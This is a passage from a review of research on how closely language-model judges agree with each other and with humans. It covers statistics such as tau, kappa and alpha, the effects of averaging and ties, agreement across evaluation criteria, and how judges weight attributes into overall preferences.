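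| Unit | All errors | Incorrect facts | Misleading statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Single texts | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Whole systems | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The judges' marks are the same in every row. The correlation rises because a judge who is too harsh on one text is often too lenient on another by the same system, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

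A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that a judge's score for an answer is the quality of the system that wrote it plus random error, and that different judges' errors are independent. Let V be the variance of quality across systems (a measure of how spread out they are), E the variance of the error on one answer, and k the number of answers per system. The expected correlation between two equally noisy judges is then

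V / (V + E/k)

If E is four times V, the judges correlate at 0.20 on single answers but at 0.95 on averages of 74 answers. If the systems were half as far apart, V would fall to a quarter of its value, and the correlations would be 0.06 and 0.82. The judges are equally noisy in all four cases. The model leaves out real differences between answers by the same system, but it shows why averaging over many answers and including very unequal systems both raise a correlation.

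Human annotators also agree more on system averages than on single texts. In a smaller test by Song and colleagues, three annotators had an alpha of 0.58 for error counts in single texts and 0.90 for system averages.

Averaging can also obscure differences in how well judges agree on each criterion. On single texts, the two model judges agreed much better on incorrect facts than on misleading statements (0.68 against 0.33), but the gap was less than half as large for whole systems (0.94 against 0.78). A study that compares objective and holistic criteria only through system rankings may therefore understate the difference in agreement between them.

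*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that go beyond what the user asked for, reports a similar contrast. Pairs of judges had kappas of 0.35 to 0.46 on single labels and rhos of 0.64 to 0.89 on the ranking of systems. Some of that rise comes from switching from kappa to rho, so it doesn't measure the effect of averaging alone.

For pairwise verdicts, it also matters which pairs the judges disagree on. Researchers often turn such verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a strength and calculates the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their strengths. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, note that two items of nearly equal strength should each win about half the time. Changing a verdict on such a pair hardly affects the ranking, whereas a wrong verdict on two very unequal items counts heavily against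 the correct order.

Brocai and Becker tested six judges on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for difficulty. When the two texts in a pair swapped order, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two judges' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with rhos of 0.68 and 0.69. Across these texts and a collection of student essays, a judge's consistency on very unequal pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking. For close pairs, the correlation was only 0.25. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more on leaderboards of similarly strong models.

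However, averaging does not correct for a judge that favours particular systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine systems in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted for one answer. The judges' kappas with the votes were all low, between 0.05 and 0.30. The taus between their rankings of the systems and the ranking from the votes varied much more, from 0.17 to 0.89. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 and a tau of 0.89, so its disagreements with individual voters had little effect on its ranking. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17.

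Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, and extra verdicts did not correct this. Of 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear preference, Luna failed to reproduce it reliably on 16, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may have contributed. Han and Kim also caution that a tau for nine systems is coarse. The difference between 0.89 and 0.67 comes from four of the 36 pairs.

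Agreement on rankings can also be poor across an entire task. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, changing the judge often reordered the models, and the rank correlation (rho) between judges and humans was typically 0.35 or less.

### Magis-Bench and the order of closely matched systems

*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement in this literature. The study gave 23 models 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for magistrates, some of which required a complete court judgment. Four model judges scored each answer from 0 to 10 using the examiners' official rubric. W for the ranking of the 23 systems was 0.984, and tau averaged 0.913 over the six pairs of judges, which means that two judges disagreed on average about the order of about 11 of the 253 pairs of systems. Leaving out any one judge moved no system by more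 than two places.

The judges were likely to agree on the ranking because each system's score was an average over 74 questions, and those averages ranged widely, from 1.82 to 6.97. Any competent judge should be able to tell the top system from the bottom one. The judges agreed less about the scores themselves. One judge gave the top system an average of 7.43 and another gave it 6.45, a larger difference than the gap between first and fifth place.

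Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, object to relying on correlations of this kind. Adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones. Developers usually want to compare a few strong candidates or small variations on one design, so a correlation across systems of widely varying quality may be a poor guide to how well the judge makes those comparisons.

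Calculated from the scores that Pires and colleagues published, W is about 0.89 for the top five systems alone. All four judges put the same systems first and second and differed only over third, fourth and fifth place. For the nine systems in 9th to 17th place, whose averages all lie between 3.84 and 4.41, W is about 0.74, equivalent to a mean rho of 0.65. This panel had more trouble ranking closely matched systems, wherever they were in the table, than ranking the best ones.

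Even when all four judges agree on first and second place, it remains uncertain which system is better. The confidence intervals for the top five overlap, so a different set of examinations might have changed their order. The judges' agreement doesn't measure this uncertainty because they all read the same answers to the same questions.

The choice of systems can also lower a correlation, as an experiment by Balog and colleagues shows. They used human relevance labels to construct six orderings of search results, one ideal and five with deliberate errors. Three Gemini judges ranked these six with a tau of 0.60 on one set of queries and 0.87 on another, reversing three of the 15 pairs on the first set and one on the second. When the researchers added eight real search systems, tau fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The judges tended to score search systems built on language models above the orderings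 constructed from human labels, a bias the first comparison could not have exposed. A judge's rank correlation on one set of systems may therefore not carry over to another.

### Scores bunched at the top of the scale

Many judges give nearly everything a high score. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) deliberately used closely matched answers from two models, whose average scores were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. This bunching of scores creates ties. It also lowers rank correlation, partly because the real differences between answers become small compared with the judges' random errors, as when V shrinks in the formula above.

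Suppose one judge scores five answers 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10, and another scores them 9, 9, 9, 10 and 9. They agree exactly on three answers and differ by one point on the other two. Each judge scores the two answers differently in four of the ten possible pairs. Only the pair made up of the last two answers is scored differently by both judges, and they rank those answers in opposite orders. Tau-b is therefore −1/√(4 × 4) = −0.25, which looks like active disagreement even though it comes from one-point differences on two answers.

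Ties can lower tau-b even when the judges never contradict each other. If the first judge had given 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the second 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10, there would be four concordant pairs and no discordant ones. Tau-b would be only 4/√(10 × 4) = 0.63, because the second judge gives equal scores in six of the ten pairs.

Counting ties separately from reversals is therefore useful. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) did this for pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs, or 92.6% if ties count as correct. For InternLM2.5 20B, the figures were 16.9% and 85.9%. The two judges look fairly similar when ties count as correct, but when ties are excluded, Llama chose correctly in about 87% of the remaining pairs and InternLM in about 55%, little better than guessing.

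When scores are bunched together, a low correlation may mean that the judges can't tell good answers from bad, or that the answers are about equally good. Including some answers with known faults, as Balog and colleagues did with their search results, helps distinguish the two explanations. It also widens the spread of quality, which tends to raise the correlation, so the figures with and without the faulty answers should appear separately.

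## How far judges agree on different kinds of criteria

Agreement figures depend heavily on the statistic used and the outputs judged, so the best evidence on how criteria differ comes from studies in which the same judges applied several criteria to the same outputs. These studies don't show that judges agree more on matters of fact than on matters of taste. In one, two judges agreed well on whether answers formed a unified account, but hardly at all on whether the answers' claims came from their sources.

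### How consistently one judge applies a criterion

Changes in a judge's verdicts from run to run limit how well it can agree with other judges. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each judge repeatedly on a factual task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, and on the preference task with MT-Bench conversations. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with itself.

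Llama 3.1 had an alpha of 0.33 on the factual task and 0.27 on the preference task. A DeepSeek-R1 model had 0.63 and 0.51, and Qwen 3 had 0.79 and 0.56. All three were more consistent on the factual task, but the two tasks used different texts and different versions of alpha, so the size of the gap means little. Consistency varied more between judges than between tasks. Qwen was more consistent about preferences than Llama was about facts, even though Llama had the source document in its prompt. These runs used random sampling, which partly explains why the judges were less stable than several that Norman and colleagues tested without it.

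Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the judges rate one set of summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria, which is a fairer comparison. DeepSeek and Qwen were highly consistent on agreement with the source, a factual criterion, and on coherence (how well the sentences fit together), which is more a matter of judgment. All three judges were inconsistent on fluency, even though the prompt listed grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure as things to check. If most of the summaries were fluent, their scores would bunch together, which lowers alpha and would explain at least part of the inconsistency. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a list of things to check is enough to make ratings stable.

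### A factual criterion with almost no agreement

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) provides the sharpest contrast between criteria. It compared two systems for answering questions about 24 research papers. One system retrieved passages from the papers once and wrote an answer from them. The other browsed a wiki that a language model had compiled from the papers. Both systems answered the same 13 questions. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the 26 answers from 1 to 10 on four criteria without being told which system wrote each one.

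| Criterion | What the judge rates | Spearman's rho | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Gemini's average score minus GPT-5.4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between papers | Whether the answer combines findings from two or more papers | 0.81 | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| Structure | Whether it is a unified account or a string of fragments | 0.65 | 0.44 | +1.12 |
| Conflict awareness | Whether it names contradictory findings | 0.41 | 0.24 | +1.50 |
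| Groundedness | Whether its claims trace back to the source material | 0.04 | 0.04 | +2.27 |

Cochran describes the first criterion as the only one with a countable definition and groundedness as the most holistic. The judges did have to rate groundedness holistically, with one score for the whole answer, but it is a factual matter, because a source either contains a claim or doesn't. The judges agreed far more on whether an answer reads as a unified account, which is much closer to a matter of taste.

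Missing evidence explains only part of the disagreement. Both judges received the full passages that each answer cited. For the retrieval system, these passages came from the papers, so the judges could check the cited claims directly. For the wiki system, they were excerpts from pages a model had written, and the judges couldn't see whether those pages reported the papers correctly. A judge could reasonably accept the wiki page as the source or mark the answer down for relying on a paraphrase. GPT-5.4 seems to have leaned towards the stricter view, since it criticized the wiki answers in six notes for paraphrasing or losing precision.

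The judges also had to give a single score to an answer containing many claims. The retrieval system's answers contained about 12 claims on average and the wiki's about 24. Roughly an eighth of the retrieval system's claims and a quarter of the wiki's had no citation. Two judges could agree about every claim and still give different scores if one penalised missing citations more heavily.

People usually agreed on the same kind of question when it concerned one claim at a time. Cochran gave two annotators 100 claims with the passages cited for them, and they agreed in 94 cases on whether the passages supported the claim (kappa 0.81). This suggests that the facts were fairly clear, but it doesn't prove that two model judges would agree as often.

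A mistake in the same follow-up analysis shows how much a judge's verdicts depend on the text it is given. GPT-5.4 had to check each cited claim against its passages, but Cochran's script supplied only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. This affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's. With the full passages, GPT-5.4 judged 54% of the retrieval system's cited claims to be supported, up from 19%. Repeating the check with the shortened passages had changed only 19 of the 132 verdicts, so GPT-5.4 was fairly consistent even when the text it needed was missing.

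### How much weight 26 answers can bear

With only 26 answers, the correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.36 to 0.42 for groundedness and 0.61 to 0.91 for links between papers. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because the answers come in pairs on the same question. The difference between these two criteria is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the two criteria between them is much less certain.

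Gemini's tendency to give very high scores also lowered the correlation for groundedness. It gave 11 of the 13 wiki answers a 10, while GPT-5.4 gave the same 11 answers scores between 4 and 8.

But high scores can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also gave all 13 wiki answers a 10 for links between papers, the criterion on which the judges agreed most. The judges also disagreed in both directions about the groundedness of the retrieval system's answers. GPT-5.4 gave one answer a 9 and Gemini gave it a 4, while another got a 4 from GPT-5.4 and a 10 from Gemini.

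Differences between the two systems explain some of the contrast. Both judges rated the wiki far higher than the retrieval system for linking papers. GPT-5.4's averages were 9.46 and 5.38, and Gemini's were 10.00 and 5.23. Such a large gap between systems raises the correlation between the judges' scores. For groundedness, GPT-5.4 rated the retrieval system higher, by 7.00 to 6.31, while Gemini rated the wiki higher, by 9.69 to 8.15.

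Cochran also calculated how much higher each judge scored the wiki's answer than the retrieval system's on each question, then correlated the two judges' differences. The correlation was 0.71 for links between papers and between 0.30 and 0.32 for the other three criteria, so by this measure the judges agreed on groundedness about as well as on structure and conflict awareness. Their higher agreement on links, the countable criterion, is uncertain because it is based on just 13 differences.

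The result held up in a later test with a modified retrieval system. The judges' scores differed by an average of 2.54 points on groundedness and 0.92 on links between papers. Half of the answers in that test were the same wiki answers as before, so the test is only a partial replication.

Cochran avoids claiming that the countable definition caused the higher agreement. The study had only four criteria, which differed in difficulty and score distribution as well as wording. A proper test would take one criterion, write it at several levels of detail, and have the same judges apply each version to the same answers.

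### Factual checks that leave room for interpretation

Judges can disagree about what a factual criterion requires even when they can see all the relevant text. *MÖVE* used three judges (GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3) to score 200 outputs on each of several measures. The judges agreed slightly less on faithfulness, or whether the supplied context supports an answer (alpha 0.51), than on the factual correctness of summaries (alpha 0.55).

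The researchers read some of the outputs on which the judges disagreed about faithfulness. GPT-4o Mini rejected answers unless the context explicitly stated the causal link, even when they matched the reference exactly, while Llama accepted answers that followed from the meaning of the context. Both readings of "supported" are defensible, but the choice matters in practice because a public authority may well want the stricter one.

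Random variation was smaller than the disagreement between judges. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same outputs ten times, its scores for a single output had an average standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the measure, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 across the three judges. The judges also ranked the outputs differently. Spearman's rho was about as low as alpha on every measure, including 0.55 for faithfulness. GPT-4o Mini's strictness must therefore have affected some answers more than others.

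The judges agreed more about the factual correctness of short answers than of summaries. This may be partly because short answers are easier to verify, but the short answers and summaries came from different data sets, which may also have differed in how many errors they contained.

Song and colleagues found that two judges agreed much better on incorrect facts than on misleading statements. Their comparison avoids this problem because the judges marked both kinds of error in the same texts. A statement can be misleading even if every word is true, so the judge has to decide what impression a reader would get, and can't check that against the input data the way they could check a temperature.

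### When overall preference does better

Judges sometimes agree less on another criterion than on overall preference. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where to place an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. They took 258 conversations and made four versions of each answer, with the advertisement at the start, the end or one of two points in between. Eight judges compared every pair of versions on six criteria, choosing one version or a tie, once with the advertisement marked as sponsored and once with no label.

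These are the average Cohen's kappas over the 28 pairs of judges:

| Criterion | Advertisement labelled | Advertisement unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Which advertisement is easier to notice | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Overall preference | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Which version reads more naturally | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Which version seems more trustworthy | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Which version better preserves the answer's usefulness | 0.28 | 0.16 |
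| Which advertisement the judge would be more likely to click | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Judges agreed most on visibility, as one might expect from the most concrete of the six questions. Overall preference came second or nearly tied for second, well above usefulness, even though usefulness is a narrower question.

The judges disagreed partly because they interpreted the question about usefulness differently. The question was which version better preserved the usefulness of the content other than the advertisement, which was the same in both versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick declared a tie in about 70% of the labelled comparisons, which is a sensible literal answer. GPT-5.4 declared a tie in under 1%, perhaps because it counted an interruption as a loss of usefulness. On overall preference, every judge declared a tie in fewer than 5% of comparisons, so ties caused little disagreement there.

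Seven of the eight judges also shared a simple preference for where the advertisement went. They most often preferred it at the end of the answer, whether or not it had a label. Mistral-Large-3 did so only when the advertisement had a label. Judges that follow the same rule of thumb will agree on a holistic criterion without any fact to guide them, and they could well agree less if they assessed each answer carefully.

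Question order may also have contributed to the judges' agreement on overall preference. They answered all six questions in one response, with overall preference last, so their earlier answers could have influenced that one. The kappas for overall preference are close to those for naturalness and trustworthiness, which would fit this explanation, but Ai and colleagues did not test it by asking the questions separately.

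The low figures for clicking are less surprising, because a language model doesn't click on advertisements the way a reader does and so has little to base an answer on. For clicking, swapping the order of the two versions changed the underlying verdict in more than 40% of comparisons on average, compared with 25% to 33% for overall preference.

*LLMAdBench* is a narrow test because the two versions of each answer differed only in the position and local wording of the advertisement. In an ordinary comparison, judges have many more ways to disagree because they must weigh accuracy against detail, clarity and style. The study is good evidence that judges can agree more on overall preference than on narrower criteria, but it doesn't show whether this holds for factual accuracy, which was not one of its criteria.

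### Pass-or-fail criteria still divide judges

One common way to reduce disagreement is to replace an overall score with a list of pass-or-fail checks. How well this works depends a lot on the judges. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) had two panels grade the same answers against the same expert-written criteria, for tasks mostly in science and mathematics. One panel had five large open-weight models, and the other had five small ones with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters each.

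| Votes on a criterion | Large models | Small models |
|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 73% | 37% |
| Four against one | 18% | 32% |
| Three against two | 8.9% | 30.7% |

These figures imply that any two large judges agreed on about 88% of decisions and any two small ones on about 69%. The majority verdicts of the two panels matched on 84% of criteria on average.

Looram and colleagues give an example from a mathematics task. The criterion required the submission to argue that a particular object was a "3-cocycle" by showing that a certain operation on it gave zero. The submission only restated the general definition of a 3-cocycle. All five large judges failed it, but two of the small ones passed it, one on the grounds that the formula shown was the defining condition for a 3-cocycle. Although the criterion was specific, the judges still had to decide whether a general definition could stand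 in for an argument about that object.

Looram and colleagues found the same kinds of disagreement in both panels, including disputes over whether to follow a checklist literally or accept an equivalent argument, but the small models applied their standards less evenly. Longer answers appeared to divide the judges more, but the effect was small and uncertain after adjusting for other differences in a statistical model.

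The 8.9% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges passed an answer. Five judges voting at random would split three to two on 62.5% of decisions if they passed half the answers, but on only 8% if they passed a tenth. Consistent with this, the large models split least often on answers from the two lowest-scoring systems. Pass rates don't explain the gap between the panels, though, because the two panels gave each system mostly similar overall scores. The gap is good evidence that the large models applied these criteria more uniformly, but there were no human labels to check either panel's verdicts against.

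Every criterion in *AsymmetryZero* was pass-or-fail, so the study can't show whether the format itself helped. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) compared formats. It used five models to judge answers to five kinds of task, including question answering, mathematics and translation, with the same material available in several languages. The models marked each answer as correct or incorrect or, in a separate test, graded it from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu then calculated Fleiss' kappa for each model, treating its verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater.

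Kappa was higher for yes-or-no verdicts than for grades in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and task. The average was 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Fu and Liu suggest that judges are more consistent when they have fewer options.

However, the comparison favours yes-or-no verdicts because Fleiss' kappa treats near misses between grades as full disagreements. A weighted statistic might reduce or reverse the advantage. The answers being judged were also the data sets' own correct answers, so a good judge should have accepted nearly all of them, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is that common. On one question-answering set, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. The study is weak evidence that switching to yes-or-no verdicts makes a judge more consistent, and it doesn't measure whether different judges agree with each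 other.

### The studies side by side

The figures below should only be compared within a row, and the first row combines two sets of texts.

| Study | Who is compared | Statistic | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Each of three judges with itself | Krippendorff's alpha | Consistency with a source 0.33, 0.63, 0.79; overall preference 0.27, 0.51, 0.56 |
| *MÖVE* | Three judges | Krippendorff's alpha | Factual correctness of short answers 0.68, of summaries 0.55; faithfulness 0.51 |
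| Ai and colleagues | Eight judges, in pairs | Mean Cohen's kappa, labelled advertisements | Visibility 0.57; overall preference 0.47; usefulness 0.28; clicking 0.14 |
| Fu and Liu | Each of five judges with itself across languages | Mean Fleiss' kappa | Yes-or-no verdicts 0.24; grades 0.17 |
| Cochran | Two judges | Spearman's rho | Links between papers 0.81; structure 0.65; conflict awareness 0.41; groundedness 0.04 |
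| Song and colleagues | Two judges | Pearson correlation on single texts | Incorrect facts 0.68; misleading statements 0.33 |
| Looram and colleagues | Two panels of five judges | Share of three-to-two splits | Pass-or-fail criteria: large models 8.9%, small models 30.7% |

The best-supported pattern is that judges tend to agree more when the criterion says what to look for and they can find it in the text they have. Criteria about links between papers, the visibility of an advertisement and incorrect facts in a description of data all fit this pattern. The unstable fluency ratings are an exception. None of these studies changed only the wording of a criterion to isolate its effect.

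Whether a criterion is factual predicts agreement less well. Judges disagreed about groundedness and faithfulness, which both concern facts, because they had different standards for support or had to combine many small judgments into one score. Judges can reach moderate agreement on overall preference when they happen to share a preference.

None of these studies had a panel rate the same outputs for both factual accuracy and overall preference, so they don't show which produces more agreement under equal conditions. In the nearest comparison, from Haldar and Hockenmaier, judges agreed with themselves more on factual judgments, but the texts differed and agreement between judges wasn't measured.

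Agreement varies so much between criteria that a single figure for a panel is misleading. In *LLMAdBench*, the average kappa pooled over all six criteria was 0.40 for labelled advertisements, which understates the judges' agreement about visibility and is nearly three times their kappa on clicking.

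## How criterion judgments combine into an overall preference

Two judges can agree that one answer is more detailed and the other more concise, but disagree about which is better because they weight those qualities differently. They can also disagree because one of them wrongly believes that an answer contains an error. The overall verdicts look the same in both cases, so a split panel is hard to interpret without knowing why the judges disagreed.

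Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations on a large scale in *JudgeProfile*. They describe an overall preference as the result of two steps. In the first, perception, the judge compares two answers on separate attributes, such as clarity or factual accuracy. In the second, prioritization, it weighs those differences and picks a winner.

Twenty-one models, ranging from under a billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, picked the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public data sets. Each model also compared every pair on 87 attributes, one at a time and in both orders, for a total of 182.7 million calls. For each attribute, the model picked the answer that had more of it, whether or not more was better. A comparison counted only if the model picked the same answer in both orders.

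### The same differences with different weights

Cao's team used a logistic model, a standard way of predicting a choice between two options, to estimate how much each attribute mattered to a judge:

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = b + w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + … + w₈₇ × d₈₇

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of one attribute in answer A, −1 if it found more in answer B, and 0 if it gave no consistent verdict. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b accounts for any general leaning towards A or B. The researchers fitted the weights to each judge's overall choices, so the weights describe the judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

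Suppose two judges compare "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" (A) with "The Berlin Wall, which had divided the city since 1961, fell on 9 November 1989" (B). They agree that B is more detailed, that A is more concise and that the two are equally accurate. With made-up weights for these three attributes and b set to 0, the model gives:

| Attribute | Difference (d) | Judge 1's weight | Judge 2's weight |
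|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Conciseness | +1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Factual accuracy | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| **Total (s)** | | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| **Probability of choosing A** | | 27% | 73% |

The judges will usually choose different winners even though they agree about every attribute. Both give accuracy the most weight, but it has no effect here because neither rates a difference in it.

Suppose both judges have judge 1's weights and compare A with "It fell in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up." Both rate A as more concise and the other answer as more detailed. A judge that dates the fall of the wall correctly gets a total of +2.0 and chooses A with a probability of 88%. A judge that dates it to 1991 gets −4.0 and chooses A with a probability of 2%.

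These two judges disagree about only one attribute. If the comparison included 84 more attributes on which they agreed but which carried almost no weight, they would agree on 99% of attributes and their verdicts would still conflict. Judges with high average agreement on attributes may therefore still reach different verdicts because they rate an attribute differently.

### How often judges agreed about the attributes

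Across all pairs, two judges chose the same winner 74.0% of the time on average and agreed on 88.2% of the attribute comparisons. For the main analysis of conflicting verdicts, Cao and colleagues left out the two smallest models, which chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. Among the other 19, two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9% when they chose different ones.

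In one case, the judges compared two answers about home workouts and split 11 to 8 over which was better. All 19 found one answer more specific. Eighteen gave consistent verdicts on which was more insightful, and all 18 picked the other answer.

People showed a similar pattern in a small test. Seven raters agreed on 62.1% of overall choices and 92.3% of attribute comparisons. But the researchers had selected the 23 cases to make the differences easy to inspect, and they asked about only two or three attributes in each. People can therefore agree on attributes and still disagree overall, but this test doesn't measure how often that happens.

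The models' figures also depend heavily on the requirement that a judge pick the same answer in both orders for an attribute comparison to count. This removes many close calls. When two judges chose different winners, both had a usable answer for only 22% of the attribute comparisons. The researchers collected overall choices in only one order, so this filter did not apply. When they used a single order for the attributes too, agreement between judges was no longer higher on attribute comparisons (76.5%) than on overall choices (76.7%).

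The pattern reversed when "no consistent difference" counted as a third possible answer, with an average kappa of 0.491 for overall preference and 0.425 for attributes. The study is good evidence that judges agree about differences clear enough for both judges to detect reliably, but not that judging attributes is generally more reliable than judging overall quality.

### Judges often disagreed about correctness

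Agreement on some of the attributes that matter most was also much lower than the 85.9% average. The table below covers all 21 judges, whose attribute agreement averaged 83.6% when the winners differed. An attribute with a relative weight of 1 had an average influence on the judges' choices, in either direction.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Relative weight |
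|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.4 |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 3.9 |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 3.0 |
| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% | 2.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 1.2 |
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 0.8 |
| Detail | 94.4% | 92.5% | 0.6 |

Two judges picking at random would agree half the time, so 64.2% is not much agreement for a question of fact. Judges agreed far more about which answer was wordier, which they can see from the text. Whether they can tell what makes an answer correct depends largely on whether they have a reference.

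The low figures are partly a result of looking only at conflicting verdicts. Over all pairs, judges agreed on factual accuracy 83.0% of the time and on final-answer correctness 88.1% of the time. If correctness weighs heavily in a judge's choice, judges who disagree about it will often pick different winners, so these disagreements should be concentrated among the conflicting verdicts. Agreement dropped sharply on correctness and very little on verbosity and detail, as expected if many conflicting verdicts came from different beliefs about which answer was right.

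A judge's overall preference could also influence how it compares individual attributes. For example, a judge that prefers an answer for its style may be more inclined to rate it as accurate. The logistic model can't distinguish these explanations, because it only measures the association between attribute comparisons and overall choices.

The high agreement on hallucination rate is odd, since an answer with more invented claims should usually be less accurate. Judges may rate an answer as having more invented claims because it makes more claims overall. The number of claims is easy to see, which would help explain the agreement, but the study didn't test this.

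### How much of the disagreement comes from weights

Judges probably reach some conflicting verdicts because they weight attributes differently. Cao and colleagues looked at cases where two judges both gave consistent answers on at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

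Some of that 14.5% may come from the judges perceiving the responses differently. They could differ on any of the other 67 attributes, including correctness, if one of them had no consistent answer on that attribute. When the researchers required agreement on at least 40 attributes, the share of cases with different winners fell to 7.5%. But the stricter requirement also selects for pairs with more obvious differences, so neither figure isolates the effect of how the judges weight the attributes.

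The fitted weights are better evidence that judges weight the attributes differently. They were very stable when the researchers fitted them to separate halves of a judge's data, but the average correlation between two judges' weights was only 0.609. In a simulation where every judge had the same true weights, estimation error alone lowered the correlation only to 0.944. When the researchers replaced each judge's attribute comparisons with the majority's answers, the weights still differed about as much, with a correlation of 0.575.

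In that last analysis, Gemma-4-31B gave a correct final answer less weight than following instructions, and Gemma-3-27B gave it less weight than empathy. These rankings are somewhat uncertain because many of the 87 attributes overlap, and this kind of analysis can divide the credit among them in several ways.

A further test replaced one part at a time of the model used to predict a judge's choices. With the judge's own attribute comparisons and weights, the model predicted 82.2% of choices on average. Using another judge's weights lowered this to 79.9%, and using other attribute comparisons lowered it to 73.9%. The two replacements differed in size and kind, so the drops don't measure how much each step contributes to disagreement. They do suggest that judges differ noticeably in their attribute comparisons as well as in their weights.

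### Fitting the weights to a target

If a judge's comparisons are sound but its priorities are unsuitable, changing the weights should bring its verdicts closer to the desired standard. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to three quarters of the labels in each data set. On the remaining quarter, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. All 21 judges improved on average, but the gains varied greatly between data sets:

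| Data set | Original verdicts | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 65.1% | 94.4% |
| MT-Bench | 62.1% | 78.5% |
| Nectar | 64.5% | 75.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| RewardBench | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| JudgeBench | 73.2% | 70.9% |

The gain on RM-Bench is weak evidence of better judging, because in the pairs used from that benchmark, the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one was longer and more heavily formatted. The new weights could therefore favor the preferred answer mostly because of its style. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 percentage points instead of 5.5.

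On JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer, the strongest judges were less accurate when their attribute comparisons were combined than when they gave a direct verdict. Kimi-K3 fell from 93.5% to 80.5%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which had been close to guessing, rose from 50.6% to 66.9%. A strong judge's direct verdict probably uses knowledge about correctness that the attribute comparisons don't capture. On average, judges gave a consistent answer about final-answer correctness for only 35% of pairs. Part of the change may be noise, because the test had just 154 pairs and the researchers fitted 87 weights to 463 others.

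Refitting the weights suits preferences better than facts because the right weights depend on whose preferences the labels record. Choosing the wordier answer matched 79% of the labels in the Nectar data set but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, so no single set of weights could fit both well.

Refitting the weights also needs fewer labels than fine-tuning the judge. With 256 labels per data set, refitting did better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, but with all the available labels, fine-tuning did better for three of them. The researchers also tried naming the six most heavily weighted attributes in the judge's prompt, which left the judge to decide how much each one counted. This helped all four judges, but refitting weights for the same six attributes helped three of them more and the fourth by almost the same amount.

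### When separate scores become one impression

The two-step account assumes that a judge can assess one quality without being swayed by the others. Human raters often can't, because their general impression affects how they rate each quality, which psychologists call the halo effect. Five criterion scores from such a rater contain little more information than one overall score.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined criterion ratings in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Four judges compared each answer with one from a baseline model. In a single response, each judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation was above 0.93.

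Scores on different criteria can correlate without a halo effect, since a better model may write answers that are more correct, more complete and better written. But a correlation above 0.93 leaves very little room for the criteria to differ, and some of them should often conflict. For instance, a more complete answer is usually less concise.

Feuer and colleagues tried to predict the overall verdicts from the five criterion scores, using a method that allowed for interactions between criteria. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. If all the scores reflected one general impression, they should have predicted the overall verdict well.

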